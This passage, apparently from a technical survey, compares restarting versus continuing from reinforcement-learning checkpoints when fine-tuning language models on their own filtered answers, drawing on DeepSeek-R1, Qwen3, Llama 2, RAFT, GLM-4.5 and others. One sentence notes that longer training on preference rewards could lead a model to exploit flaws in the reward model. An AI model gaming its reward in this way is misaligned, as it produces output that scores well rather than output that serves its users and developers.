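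Singh and colleagues also checked whether training had narrowed the range of the model's outputs. Extra attempts at a problem help a narrowed model less, so the base model may overtake it when both get many tries. The ReST-EM model solved more problems than the base model at every number of tries tested, although its lead was usually largest with one try. It also showed no major loss on any of the 23 varied tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. These are good results for a restarted model, but Singh and colleagues did not run the same tests on a model that continued from the previous round's checkpoint.

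Restarting did not fully prevent overfitting. On APPS, accuracy on the training problems kept rising in the second round while accuracy on the test problems fell. Singh and colleagues suspect the cause is the small training set of only 2,342 problems, which the model trains on again after each restart.

Poor calibration may be another harm that restarting can't prevent. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and describes it as often improving accuracy while making calibration much worse. If the loop restarts every round, as the original STaR does, this harm must come from the samples that survive filtering or from the latest round of fine-tuning, rather than from weights carried over from earlier rounds.

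### What a restart can reset

Singh and colleagues write the training step as an optimisation problem. For a prompt x, it is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[r(x,y)\,\log \pi_{\theta}(y|x)\right]$$

Here π_t is the policy that wrote the answers, r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and θ is the weights being trained. The starting weights do not appear in the formula, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough model, and training that reached the maximum, restarting and continuing would give the same probabilities on the training prompts.

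In practice the starting point matters for two reasons. Developers stop training early (Singh and colleagues stop when the reward on held-out problems no longer improves), so the model keeps some of the behaviour it started with. The formula also does not constrain the model's behaviour on prompts outside the dataset, which depends on the starting weights and on side effects of the training.

Restarting from the reference model can only partly undo narrowed output if the training samples come from the RL checkpoint. Suppose a problem has two valid solution methods. The reference model uses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, but the RL checkpoint uses them 98% and 2% of the time. A filter that checks answers accepts both methods, so the samples it keeps are also split 98 to 2. If developers train the reference model until it matches those samples, it becomes as narrow as the checkpoint.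 It keeps more variety only if they stop training earlier, or when it is given prompts that the dataset does not cover.

The formula also implies a risk in restarting. Singh and colleagues show that repeated rounds never lower a bound on performance, provided that each new model fits the samples that passed the filter at least as well as the policy that generated them. A developer who continues starts from that policy, so any improvement in fit meets the condition. A restarted model starts with a worse fit and must first match that policy. If training ends too soon, the new model may be worse than the one it replaces.

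### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a restart on a model with 671 billion parameters. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company first made a separate model, R1-Zero, by running RL directly on the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. Accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages:

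1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. **First RL stage.** RL improved Dev1's reasoning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This gave Dev2.
3. **Sampling and SFT.** DeepSeek sampled answers from the RL checkpoint and filtered them. The first version of its report, from January 2025, gives a total of about 600,000 reasoning samples, plus about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing and factual questions. The company fine-tuned V3-Base on this data, rather than the RL checkpoint, to make Dev3.
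4. **Final RL stage.** Another 1,700 steps of RL on reasoning and general tasks turned Dev3 into R1.

The restart in stage 3 also undid the drift from V3-Base that DeepSeek had allowed during RL. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the model used to calculate it with the latest policy. The penalty therefore restrained drift within each 400-step period but did not limit the total distance from V3-Base.

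DeepSeek's scores for each checkpoint show how the model's abilities changed during training. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and C-Eval has Chinese exam questions.

| Checkpoint | Last training stage | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | SimpleQA | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 46.6 | 77.9 | 12.2 | 30.3 | 92.8 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 71.7 | 59.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 85.7 |
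| Dev2 | First RL stage | 72.0 | 74.0 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 91.9 |
| Dev3 | SFT of V3-Base on filtered and other data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 24.9 | 86.4 |
| R1 | Final RL stage | 83.3 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 30.1 | 91.8 |

Dev3 scored higher than Dev2, the RL checkpoint, on 14 of the 21 measures that DeepSeek reports. Its AIME score was four points higher, although its weights had never been through RL. This is strong evidence that training older weights on a large set of filtered answers can transfer reasoning ability to them. DeepSeek also transferred the ability to several smaller models by training them on such answers.

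The amount of data seems to matter. DeepSeek also returned to V3-Base after RL for the cold start, but fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples instead of hundreds of thousands. The resulting model, Dev1, scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

Some abilities recovered much less than mathematics did. The first RL stage raised the C-Eval score from 85.7 to 91.9, but Dev3 kept only 0.7 points of that 6.2-point gain. The final RL stage then restored nearly all of it. SimpleQA showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. A developer who looked only at mathematics and coding scores would have concluded that the samples that passed rejection sampling had preserved all the gains from the first RL stage.

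The restart also doesn't account for all of Dev3's gains, because Stage 3 added new data. DeepSeek credits the general and software engineering data for the improvements on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, DeepSeek would have had to fine-tune Dev2 on the same 800,000 samples and compare the result with Dev3. The stage scores include no such model, so they show that restarting can work at this scale, but not that it works better than continuing from Dev2.

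DeepSeek had used a similar method for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model it released in December 2024. According to the model's technical report, the company used SFT and RL to train expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, filtered their answers by rejection sampling, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the results. The expert models served only as sources of data, which let several of them contribute to one model without anyone having to combine their weights.

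### Tencent's reason for restarting

Tencent gave a more explicit argument for a restart in July 2026. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents, which the company trained with RL, then a restart, then more RL. After the first RL stage, Tencent took questions from a large pool that had only short answers and sampled four reasoned answers to each from the RL checkpoint. It then applied three filters:

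- The final answer had to score above a threshold under the reward used in RL.
- A language model judged the reasoning and rejected incoherent or repetitive chains, as well as those that took shortcuts or were poorly grounded in the image.
- Tencent favoured questions on which the sampled answers agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

Tencent fine-tuned the pretraining checkpoint on the surviving examples, about one million, and the remaining short-answer data. It wrote that continuing from the RL checkpoint "would carry over its narrow end-of-RL distribution".

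However, the samples that passed the filters came from that same narrow distribution, and the third filter may have narrowed them further by favouring questions that the checkpoint answered consistently. If the restarted model has broader abilities, they likely come from the wide pool of questions, the short-answer data and whatever the pretraining weights retained. Tencent could have used the same questions and data to continue from the RL checkpoint, so only the retained behaviour is a reason to restart.

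In the sections on training, Tencent gives this reason without an ablation, an experiment that changes one choice and keeps the rest fixed. Its main comparison is with other finished models. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 averages 65.6 across 38 benchmarks and the strongest rival of similar size, Qwen3.6-A3B, averages 61.2, but the two models differ in far more than their starting weights. Tencent also ran the cycle only once, so its results can't show whether damage builds up over repeated rounds, which is the main worry behind restarting.

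### Direct comparisons

*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong et al., 2024) reports the largest advantage for restarting. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each of the 100 that the model still got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote a similar problem with a solution. They added these to the training data and repeated the process for ten rounds. Restarting from the pretrained model each round gave 23.75% accuracy on the test set, while continuing from the previous round's model gave 14.71%. On CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about legal rulings, restarting gave 64.50% and continuing gave 60.50%.

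Lee and colleagues attribute the continued model's lower test score to overfitting on the small starting set, and their data counts support this explanation. On GSM8K, the restarted runs produced 471 new problems and the continued runs produced 230. Each mistake produced one new problem, which implies that the model made about 47 mistakes per round on the original 100 problems when restarted and about 23 when continued.

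The same counts make the nine-point gap hard to interpret, because the restarted model also had more training data. In RFT, a restarted model would probably have less. LLM2LLM generates new training data from a model's mistakes, while RFT keeps the model's correct answers, so a model that had memorised its training problems would produce more data for the next round.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (Salemi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares starting points for training a model to write emails, abstracts, reviews and other texts in a particular user's style. The method, REST-PG, begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which Gemma 2B trains on reasoning that Gemma 7B wrote about each user's preferences. The researchers then sample answers from this SFT checkpoint, keep those that a judge model gives the top score, and train again.

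For one round, Salemi and colleagues ran this last step from both the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The run from the SFT checkpoint scored lower on all four tasks, averaging 96% of the other run's performance. In the standard procedure, the answers come from the SFT checkpoint, so they were on-policy for the lower-scoring run. Salemi and colleagues believe the base model could learn new reasoning more freely because patterns from earlier training did not constrain it. They did not test this explanation, which is close to an argument about lost plasticity.

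A simpler possibility is that restarting worked because it discarded a first SFT stage that had not helped. The SFT checkpoint averaged 0.391 on the benchmark, compared with 0.398 for a model trained on the users' texts without added reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gemma 7B was also the judge in both the filter and the final evaluation, so a model that had learned to produce text Gemma 7B rates highly would have scored well.

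### Do the results carry over to RL checkpoints?

The experiments with LLM2LLM, REST-PG and ReST-EM all discarded weights from supervised training. In LLM2LLM, the restarted model still received every example from the earlier rounds, so restarting removed only the side effects of training on them repeatedly. RL is different because developers usually keep only a small part of the training data. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, many of them wrong. The policy learned what to avoid from the wrong answers, but a filter removes them.

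The overfitting that Lee and colleagues describe is also less of a threat in RL. Their continued model trained on the same 100 worked solutions in all ten rounds, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times and wrote new answers each time. RL can still narrow a model's output or weaken its other skills, but an experiment on memorised examples is a poor guide to the size of these effects.

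*EvolveSearch* (2025) is closer to the case at issue. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, to answer questions by searching the web. Each round began with RL on 8,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each. They kept the attempts that had the right format and a correct answer. For each question, they chose the attempt with the most searches, then took the 2,000 with the most searches overall, including some from earlier rounds. They fine-tuned the original Qwen model on these attempts and started the next round of RL from the result.

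They compared this with a model trained only with RL, on the same questions with the same settings. The table gives average accuracy after each round.

| Round | Restarts, familiar datasets | RL only, familiar datasets | Restarts, new datasets | RL only, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2% | 74.5% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 73.8% | 53.7% | 53.2% |

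On the familiar datasets, the RL-only model stopped improving and then got worse, while the restarted model kept improving. This would be expected if continued RL were reducing the model's capacity to learn. In round three, the restarted model led by only 2.4 points on a test of 2,048 questions and by only half a point on the new datasets.

The two methods start from different weights, and only the restarted model had an SFT stage, on data that favoured attempts with many searches. Those examples might have helped the RL checkpoint just as much. Zhang and colleagues credit a better starting model for RL, but to separate the effects of the examples and the restart, they would need a third run that fine-tunes the RL checkpoint on the same 2,000 attempts.

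These experiments make restarting a sensible default when a team has little data and its earlier rounds were supervised. They give much weaker support for discarding an RL checkpoint. DeepSeek's scores are the best evidence that a team can discard one and keep its reasoning gains, but they also show that the samples did not transfer some abilities.

### The cost of restarting and attempts to avoid it

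A restarted model can learn only what the samples contain. If RL taught the checkpoint to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and the new dataset has only clear mathematics problems, the restarted model will not learn that habit. A model trained further from the checkpoint starts with the habit, though it may lose it during training. To carry the habit over in a restart, developers have to know that it exists, include prompts that bring it out, and use a filter that accepts the resulting answers.

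Teams usually run RL again after restarting, partly to recover what the samples left out. DeepSeek's final RL stage restored the C-Eval score. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Tencent also ran a second RL stage. Zhang and colleagues repeated RL in every round, generating 128,000 new attempts each time, and they list the extra computation as a limitation of their method.

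Extra SFT data may not reduce the need for RL. Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent on between 4,000 and 16,000 SFT examples, then ran the same RL stage on each resulting model. Accuracy on the familiar datasets stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%, so 4,000 examples were enough to give RL a good start, and quadrupling that number did not help further.

Merging offers a possible way to avoid repeating RL. Suppose a team starts from weights θ₀ and trains two branches separately, one with SFT and one with RL. If the SFT branch changes the weights by Δ_S and the RL branch changes them by Δ_R, a plain average of the two models is

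$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_R$$

The merged model has half of each change. It may keep both sets of skills if their effects on the model are compatible, but the formula does not guarantee this.

Tencent used merging at the end of its process, though for a different purpose. From the restarted model, it trained one RL specialist on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing to an object, and another on tasks with mostly right-or-wrong answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Graded tasks favoured short, precise answers and right-or-wrong tasks favoured longer reasoning, so training one model on both would have forced a compromise. Tencent then merged the two specialists' weights into the final model. Both specialists had been through RL, so this merge doesn't test whether merging can transfer an existing RL checkpoint's gains to a new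 supervised branch.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports a closer test. Averaging the weights from before and after RL gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than the other methods compared. This recovers abilities from the earlier model but adds no new supervised training. A team with a new SFT branch and a finished RL checkpoint could average them in the same way with very little compute, then test whether half of each model's weight change is enough to keep the skills the team needs.

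## The case for continuing from the latest checkpoint

Continuing from the RL checkpoint starts the new round with everything the model learned in RL, including behaviors that nobody thought to write prompts for. Any loss must then come from the new round's updates, which supporters of continuing expect to be small if the model trains on its own best answers. Averaging the checkpoint with a supervised branch, by contrast, gives up part of what each model learned.

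The earlier two-answer example shows why. The reference model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.5, and the RL checkpoint gives it 0.9. Suppose developers sample from the checkpoint and keep only the As. The kept answers have a KL divergence of 0.11 from the checkpoint and 0.69 from the reference model. A model restarted from the reference therefore has to move more than six times as far to match the same data, and most of that movement repeats what RL had already done.

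A pass-or-fail filter also slows the loop down as the model improves. At a pass rate of 0.99, the survivors' divergence from the policy that wrote them is only 0.01. Once every sample passes, the survivors are an ordinary sample of the model's answers, and training on them should on average leave the model where it is. (In practice it may not, as Thinking Machines found with Qwen3-32B.)

Best-of-K selection has no such brake, because one of the K answers always scores highest. Suppose a model learns to match its best-of-K answers exactly, and the next round again picks the best of K with the same reward model. Each winner is now equivalent to the best of K² answers from the original model, and after t rounds to the best of K^t. Putting K^t into the best-of-K bound limits the divergence from the model that began the loop to

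$$t\log K - \frac{K^t-1}{K^t}$$

With K = 8, the limit is 1.2 after one round and 5.2 after three, so the model may move little in each round and still move a lot over the whole loop.

Continuing may also reduce later training, because a checkpoint that has kept the skills it learned through RL should need less of the extra RL that DeepSeek and Tencent ran after restarting.

### RAFT, the plain version of the loop

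Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) described the loop in its simplest form in *RAFT*. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses in a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue to get an SFT checkpoint. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, sampled K answers to each, and kept the one that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. They then fine-tuned the current model on these answers for two epochs and sampled again from the result, never returning to the SFT checkpoint. The reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with K at 16 or 32, and after 15 to 18 rounds with K at 8.

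Dong and colleagues compared the loop with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the standard RL algorithm for training on human feedback. They also tracked perplexity on held-out preferred responses. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens is 1/4. A rise in perplexity on these responses means that the model has lost some of what it learned in SFT.

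| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO from the SFT checkpoint | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| RAFT from the SFT checkpoint, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 |

RAFT gained more reward than PPO, and its perplexity worsened less. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's answers on 66 and PPO's on 14. Against a second PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 against 32. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it needed so much memory that Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with it, whereas RAFT updated the whole model.

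The results only partly support the claim that a model moves little when it trains on its own answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning changed the model "rather significantly" at first. RAFT offered a better balance of reward and perplexity than PPO only once the average reward passed 1.85, and they say PPO may be preferable when developers want only a slight change.

Over the whole loop, though, the model improved far less than repeated best-of-K selection would allow. At a temperature of 1.0, the SFT checkpoint's best-of-8 answers had an average reward of 2.48. After many rounds of training, the finished model's single answers averaged only 2.14.

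Developers who want to limit drift can build the limit into the filter. Dong and colleagues ranked answers by

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the SFT checkpoint. An answer that has become much more probable since the start must now earn a higher reward to win. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to the SFT checkpoint and lowered the average reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Perplexity hardly changed (3.92 without the penalty and 3.95 with it), so staying closer to the starting policy did not help the model retain the held-out responses any better.

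The model's language narrowed when Dong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but not when they sampled at 1.0. One measure is the share of two-word sequences in the answers that are distinct, which was 0.250 for the SFT checkpoint. After RAFT with K = 8, it was 0.230 at the lower temperature and 0.263 at the higher. Low temperatures favour the model's most common phrasings, and each round of training makes those more common still.

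### Forgetting over repeated rounds

Perplexity on dialogue is a narrow test of retention. Several of the same researchers ran a broader test in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using the same loop on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained the model to follow instructions, using ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then repeatedly fine-tuned the current model on its best answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

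These losses are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the case for continuing. Every answer came from the current model, yet the model forgot skills that the reward model did not measure, and it forgot more as the rounds went on. Supporters of restarting worry about this kind of accumulating damage. The starting point was an SFT model with 3 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a large RL checkpoint.

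The researchers kept updating the policy that wrote the answers because they found this far more sample-efficient than drawing every answer from the starting checkpoint. When they tested remedies, however, they fine-tuned the starting checkpoint on winning answers collected along the way. Their comparison of remedies is therefore better evidence about training older weights on the loop's data than about repairing a model whose weights have carried over through every round.

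One remedy was replay, which mixes older data into the new training set. The researchers added up to four times as much pretraining text as there was preference-training data. On two of the three groups of benchmarks, replay still did worse than averaging the weights from before and after training. The researchers suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to protect such a wide range of abilities.

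### Continuing without narrowing

Dong and colleagues measured how much the model's wording varied, but a model can vary its wording and still try the same approach to every problem. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) offers a better test. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further supervised training on Lean tasks.

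In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and the researchers selected the shortest one that the Lean compiler accepted. They fine-tuned the current model to produce this version from the proof it replaced, but only if it was at least 20% shorter, so that the model would learn substantial simplifications. They used the shortened proofs as the next round's prompts. From the second round, they also trained the model to turn each original proof into its latest short version.

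The table gives the average reduction in proof length on two sets of problems, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench, using either one attempt at each proof or the best of 32. The last row gives the results of training the round-two model with a variant of GRPO instead of running a third round.

| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
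|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Round 2, then RL | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

The best-of-32 results rose in every round on both sets. If the loop had been narrowing the model's approaches, extra attempts would have become less useful and these results would have stalled or fallen. RL gave much better results with one attempt but lowered the best-of-32 result on PutnamBench from 24.7% to 21.1%, which *ProofOptimizer* describes as a collapse in diversity.

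Carrying weights from round to round therefore does not always narrow a model, at least over three rounds with fresh prompts. But this is less reassuring for a team that already has an RL checkpoint, because *ProofOptimizer* applied RL last, so no round of filtered fine-tuning started from the narrowed model. In such a round, the narrowed model would also have written the training answers. *ProofOptimizer* tested only proof shortening and proof writing, so we don't know whether the model kept its ability to chat or follow instructions.

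### Llama 2's five versions

In 2023, Meta used rejection sampling on a much larger scale to train Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta began with SFT on 27,540 examples written by human annotators. It then compared 180 of these with the resulting model's answers, which were often about as good. Meta concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing them.

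*Llama 2* describes five successive versions of the model after supervised fine-tuning, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators compared pairs of answers in weekly batches, and Meta used their preferences to train better reward models. For each new version, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the newest 70B model, used its latest reward model to choose the best, and fine-tuned on those. It also readjusted the sampling temperature as training progressed.

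Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. To keep its reward models accurate, Meta collected new preferences on the latest model's answers before each round. A team that continues from its latest checkpoint but keeps an old reward model would be omitting this part of Meta's method.

Only the 70B model generated its own training data. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B model's highest-scoring answers, so their data was off-policy throughout. Meta left studying the effects of this for future work. Dong and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached an average reward of 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA-7B's highest-scoring answers and 0.21 when it trained on its own. Its perplexity on held-out responses was slightly worse with LLaMA-7B's answers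 (6.63, compared with 6.47).

Meta used only rejection sampling for the early versions, until RLHF (V4). After that, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled checkpoint before sampling again. In rejection sampling, one policy generates all the answers before fine-tuning begins, while PPO draws new answers after each update. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and penalised divergence from the original policy.

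The Llama 2 paper doesn't make clear whether V4 or V5 was the first version to include PPO. If it was V4, only V5 began by sampling from a model that had been through PPO; if it was V5, no version did. Llama 2 therefore includes at most one round of rejection sampling after RL in the narrower sense of PPO or GRPO, although it is often the first example raised in discussions of continuing from an RL checkpoint.

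The best-known setback came at V3, which was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Through V3, Meta had trained each version only on answers from the version before it, so V3 learned from V2's answers alone. For later versions, Meta added the top answers from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. Meta reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but it gives no figures for the improvement, the decline in rhyming, or the number of old answers added. It also doesn't say whether other abilities had declined.

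Meta's evaluations of progress were poorly suited to finding such a loss, because an average over hundreds of prompts can rise while the model loses a skill that few of them test. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above the ChatGPT of the time on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Meta's researchers noticed the problem with rhymes by reading the model's output.

### Did Llama 2 carry its weights over?

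Meta could sample from the newest model without also training that model's weights. The most direct evidence of which weights it trained is a remark in *Llama 2* that the temperature rescaling happens over a constant number of steps for each model, "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version".

Taken literally, this describes a restart. Each version would have started from the same older weights and benefited from earlier versions only by training on their answers. Llama 2 would then belong with STaR and ReST-EM, even though developers often cite it as an example of continuing from the latest checkpoint.

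But the sentence is about temperature and may only describe how Meta compared temperatures. "Base model" could also mean the pretrained Llama 2, the SFT model, or whichever model Meta started from in that round. Meta uses such terms loosely elsewhere, describing PPO as optimising "the pretrained language model" although it applied PPO to a chat model that had already gone through rejection sampling.

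Other passages fit better with continuing. Meta says it refined the chat model iteratively, and argues that repeated updates made rejection sampling more like PPO. After V3, it also used a method called Ghost Attention to train the model to keep following an instruction over many turns of conversation. If Meta had restarted from the pretrained weights for V4, it would have had to repeat that training, and it does not mention doing so.

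The trouble with rhymes has a different explanation under each reading. If V3 continued from V2's weights, fine-tuning may have overwritten the skill, and the older answers later helped restore it. If V3 started from older weights, it had no skill from V1 or V2 to overwrite, and V2's winning answers may have contained too few good rhymes to teach the skill. Adding older answers would help in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. Meta cites research on forgetting when it discusses the problem, which suggests it had the first explanation in mind, but it calls for further investigation into the causes.

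Replaying earlier answers is therefore useful whether a team starts from the latest checkpoint or the reference model, because training only on the latest model's answers can lose skills that earlier answers would have preserved. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) describes another form of replay over four rounds of rejection sampling. In each round, about 15% of the training data were original responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers from several models. Those responses stay the same as the policy changes, but they are off-policy from the start.

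### Qwen3's SFT stage after RL

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the clearest example of a company fine-tuning an RL checkpoint on that checkpoint's own filtered answers. Alibaba trained its two flagship models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** SFT on a small set of long reasoned answers, which an earlier Alibaba model had written, taught the model basic patterns of reasoning.
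2. **Reasoning RL.** Alibaba used GRPO on 3,995 problems with verifiable answers. In 170 training steps, the 235B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** A further round of SFT taught the model to answer either with or without written reasoning, as the user chose.
4. **General RL.** Alibaba trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following and tool use.

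(The smaller Qwen3 models, including the 8B model in the Thinking Machines case, skipped these stages and learned from the flagships by distillation.)

In the third stage, Alibaba continued from the weights of the reasoning-RL checkpoint and trained on two kinds of data. The first was answers with reasoning. To keep the new SFT from harming the checkpoint's performance, Alibaba had the checkpoint answer the questions from stage 1, the cold start, and filtered the answers by rejection sampling. RL had not trained the model directly on these questions, because it used only problems left out of the cold start.

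The second kind consisted of answers without reasoning. Alibaba curated these to cover coding, mathematics, instruction-following, translation, creative writing and other tasks, and checked their quality against automatically generated checklists. These answers taught the model to respond without reasoning, and Alibaba included the checkpoint's own answers to preserve its ability to reason. Mixing the two lets a team add a behaviour its model lacks, which pure self-training can't do, while keeping part of the dataset on-policy.

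Alibaba tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages. The table shows some of its scores with reasoning switched on. CounterFactQA checks whether the model recognises questions based on false premises, and LengthCtrl checks whether its writing meets length requirements. Both are internal Alibaba tests.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After the SFT stage | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
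| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

Alibaba reports scores on 12 benchmarks for this mode before and after the SFT stage. Eight scores rose and four fell. The largest fall was 1.9 points on AIME, or about half a problem out of 30. The model kept nearly all of the reasoning ability it had gained from RL while it learned to answer in a second way.

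The small losses are still informative because they fell on the skills that RL had trained most directly. Alibaba conjectures that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems, and says it accepted this in exchange for versatility. General RL then lowered the AIME and LiveCodeBench scores a little further, so SFT was not the only stage that caused losses.

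As in the Thinking Machines case, the protection was good but incomplete. Alibaba's results show that SFT on an RL checkpoint need not destroy its reasoning, even when much of the new data teaches a different style of answer. They do not show how much of the protection came from the resampled answers. That would require repeating the stage with reasoning data from another model, or with none, and comparing the losses. Alibaba also reports no version that restarted from the base model on the same data, so the results cannot show that continuing was the better choice.

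DeepSeek's restarted model gained on AIME but lost 5.5 points on C-Eval, whereas Qwen3-32B lost a little on AIME and only 0.4 points on MMLU-Redux. This is roughly what one would expect if continuing better preserves knowledge that the new dataset does not cover. However, two models are too few to establish this, and the models and their data differ too much for a fair comparison.

### Self-distillation that may be a restart

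*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a Zhipu AI model, describes two steps in which the company trained on answers from its RL checkpoints.

Zhipu first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, each with a short round of SFT followed by RL. It then collected millions of samples from the experts and trained the base model on them. This is a restart like DeepSeek's, although Zhipu calls the stage self-distillation. Zhipu filtered the samples by removing repetitive or badly formatted answers, checking objective answers for correctness, scoring subjective ones with reward models, and confirming that agent runs had used tools properly and reached the right end state.

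Zhipu also made the dataset harder by ranking prompts by response length and dropping the half with the shortest responses. Longer responses are a rough sign of difficulty, so this counteracts the tendency of easy prompts to dominate the samples that pass rejection sampling. Training on the remaining half improved results on mathematics and science by 2% to 4%, and sampling four responses for each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%.

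The second step was for agent tasks, where RL is slow because the model must take many actions before it earns a reward. When RL reached a set number of steps or stopped improving the model, Zhipu replaced the original cold-start data with answers from the RL-trained model, used them to produce a better SFT model, and resumed RL from that model on harder tasks.

*GLM-4.5* does not specify which weights that SFT began from. The word "replaced" suggests that Zhipu reran the cold start with better answers, which would mean discarding the RL weights each time. It may instead have continued training the old SFT model. Either way, it would not have fine-tuned the RL checkpoint itself. This somewhat weakens the argument that continuing from the latest checkpoint saves work, since Zhipu had an unusually strong reason to keep the results of compute-intensive RL and apparently still chose to transfer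 them as text.

Another of Zhipu's experiments suggests a danger in continuing. Zhipu took a smaller model that could already write answers of up to 64,000 tokens and compared RL at that full length with RL that began with a shorter limit and raised it in stages. The shorter limits made the model's answers shorter and its performance worse, and the final stage at full length did not undo the damage. A model that continues from such a checkpoint starts with the same problem, and more training may not fix it. Teams that continue by default therefore still need to save earlier checkpoints so they can return to one after a bad stage.

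### The recipes compared

Of the recipes below, only Qwen3's third stage clearly fine-tunes the weights of an RL checkpoint on that checkpoint's own filtered answers. The loops in RAFT, *ProofOptimizer* and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* carry weights from one round to the next but start from supervised models. DeepSeek-R1 and the most recent of these models, Tencent's Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, are included for contrast.

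| Recipe | Source of samples | Filter | Starting weights | Older or other data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Current model | Highest reward-model score | Current model, beginning from an SFT checkpoint | None |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | Current model | Highest reward-model score | Current model in the main loop; starting checkpoint in tests of remedies | Pretraining text in the replay test only |
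| *ProofOptimizer* | Current model | Shortest proof that compiles, if at least 20% shorter | Current model, beginning from a supervised Lean model | Original proofs return as prompts |
| Llama 2, up to V3 | Newest 70B chat model | Highest reward-model score | Unclear | None |
| Llama 2, after V3 | Newest 70B chat model | Highest reward-model score | Unclear | Top answers from all earlier rounds |
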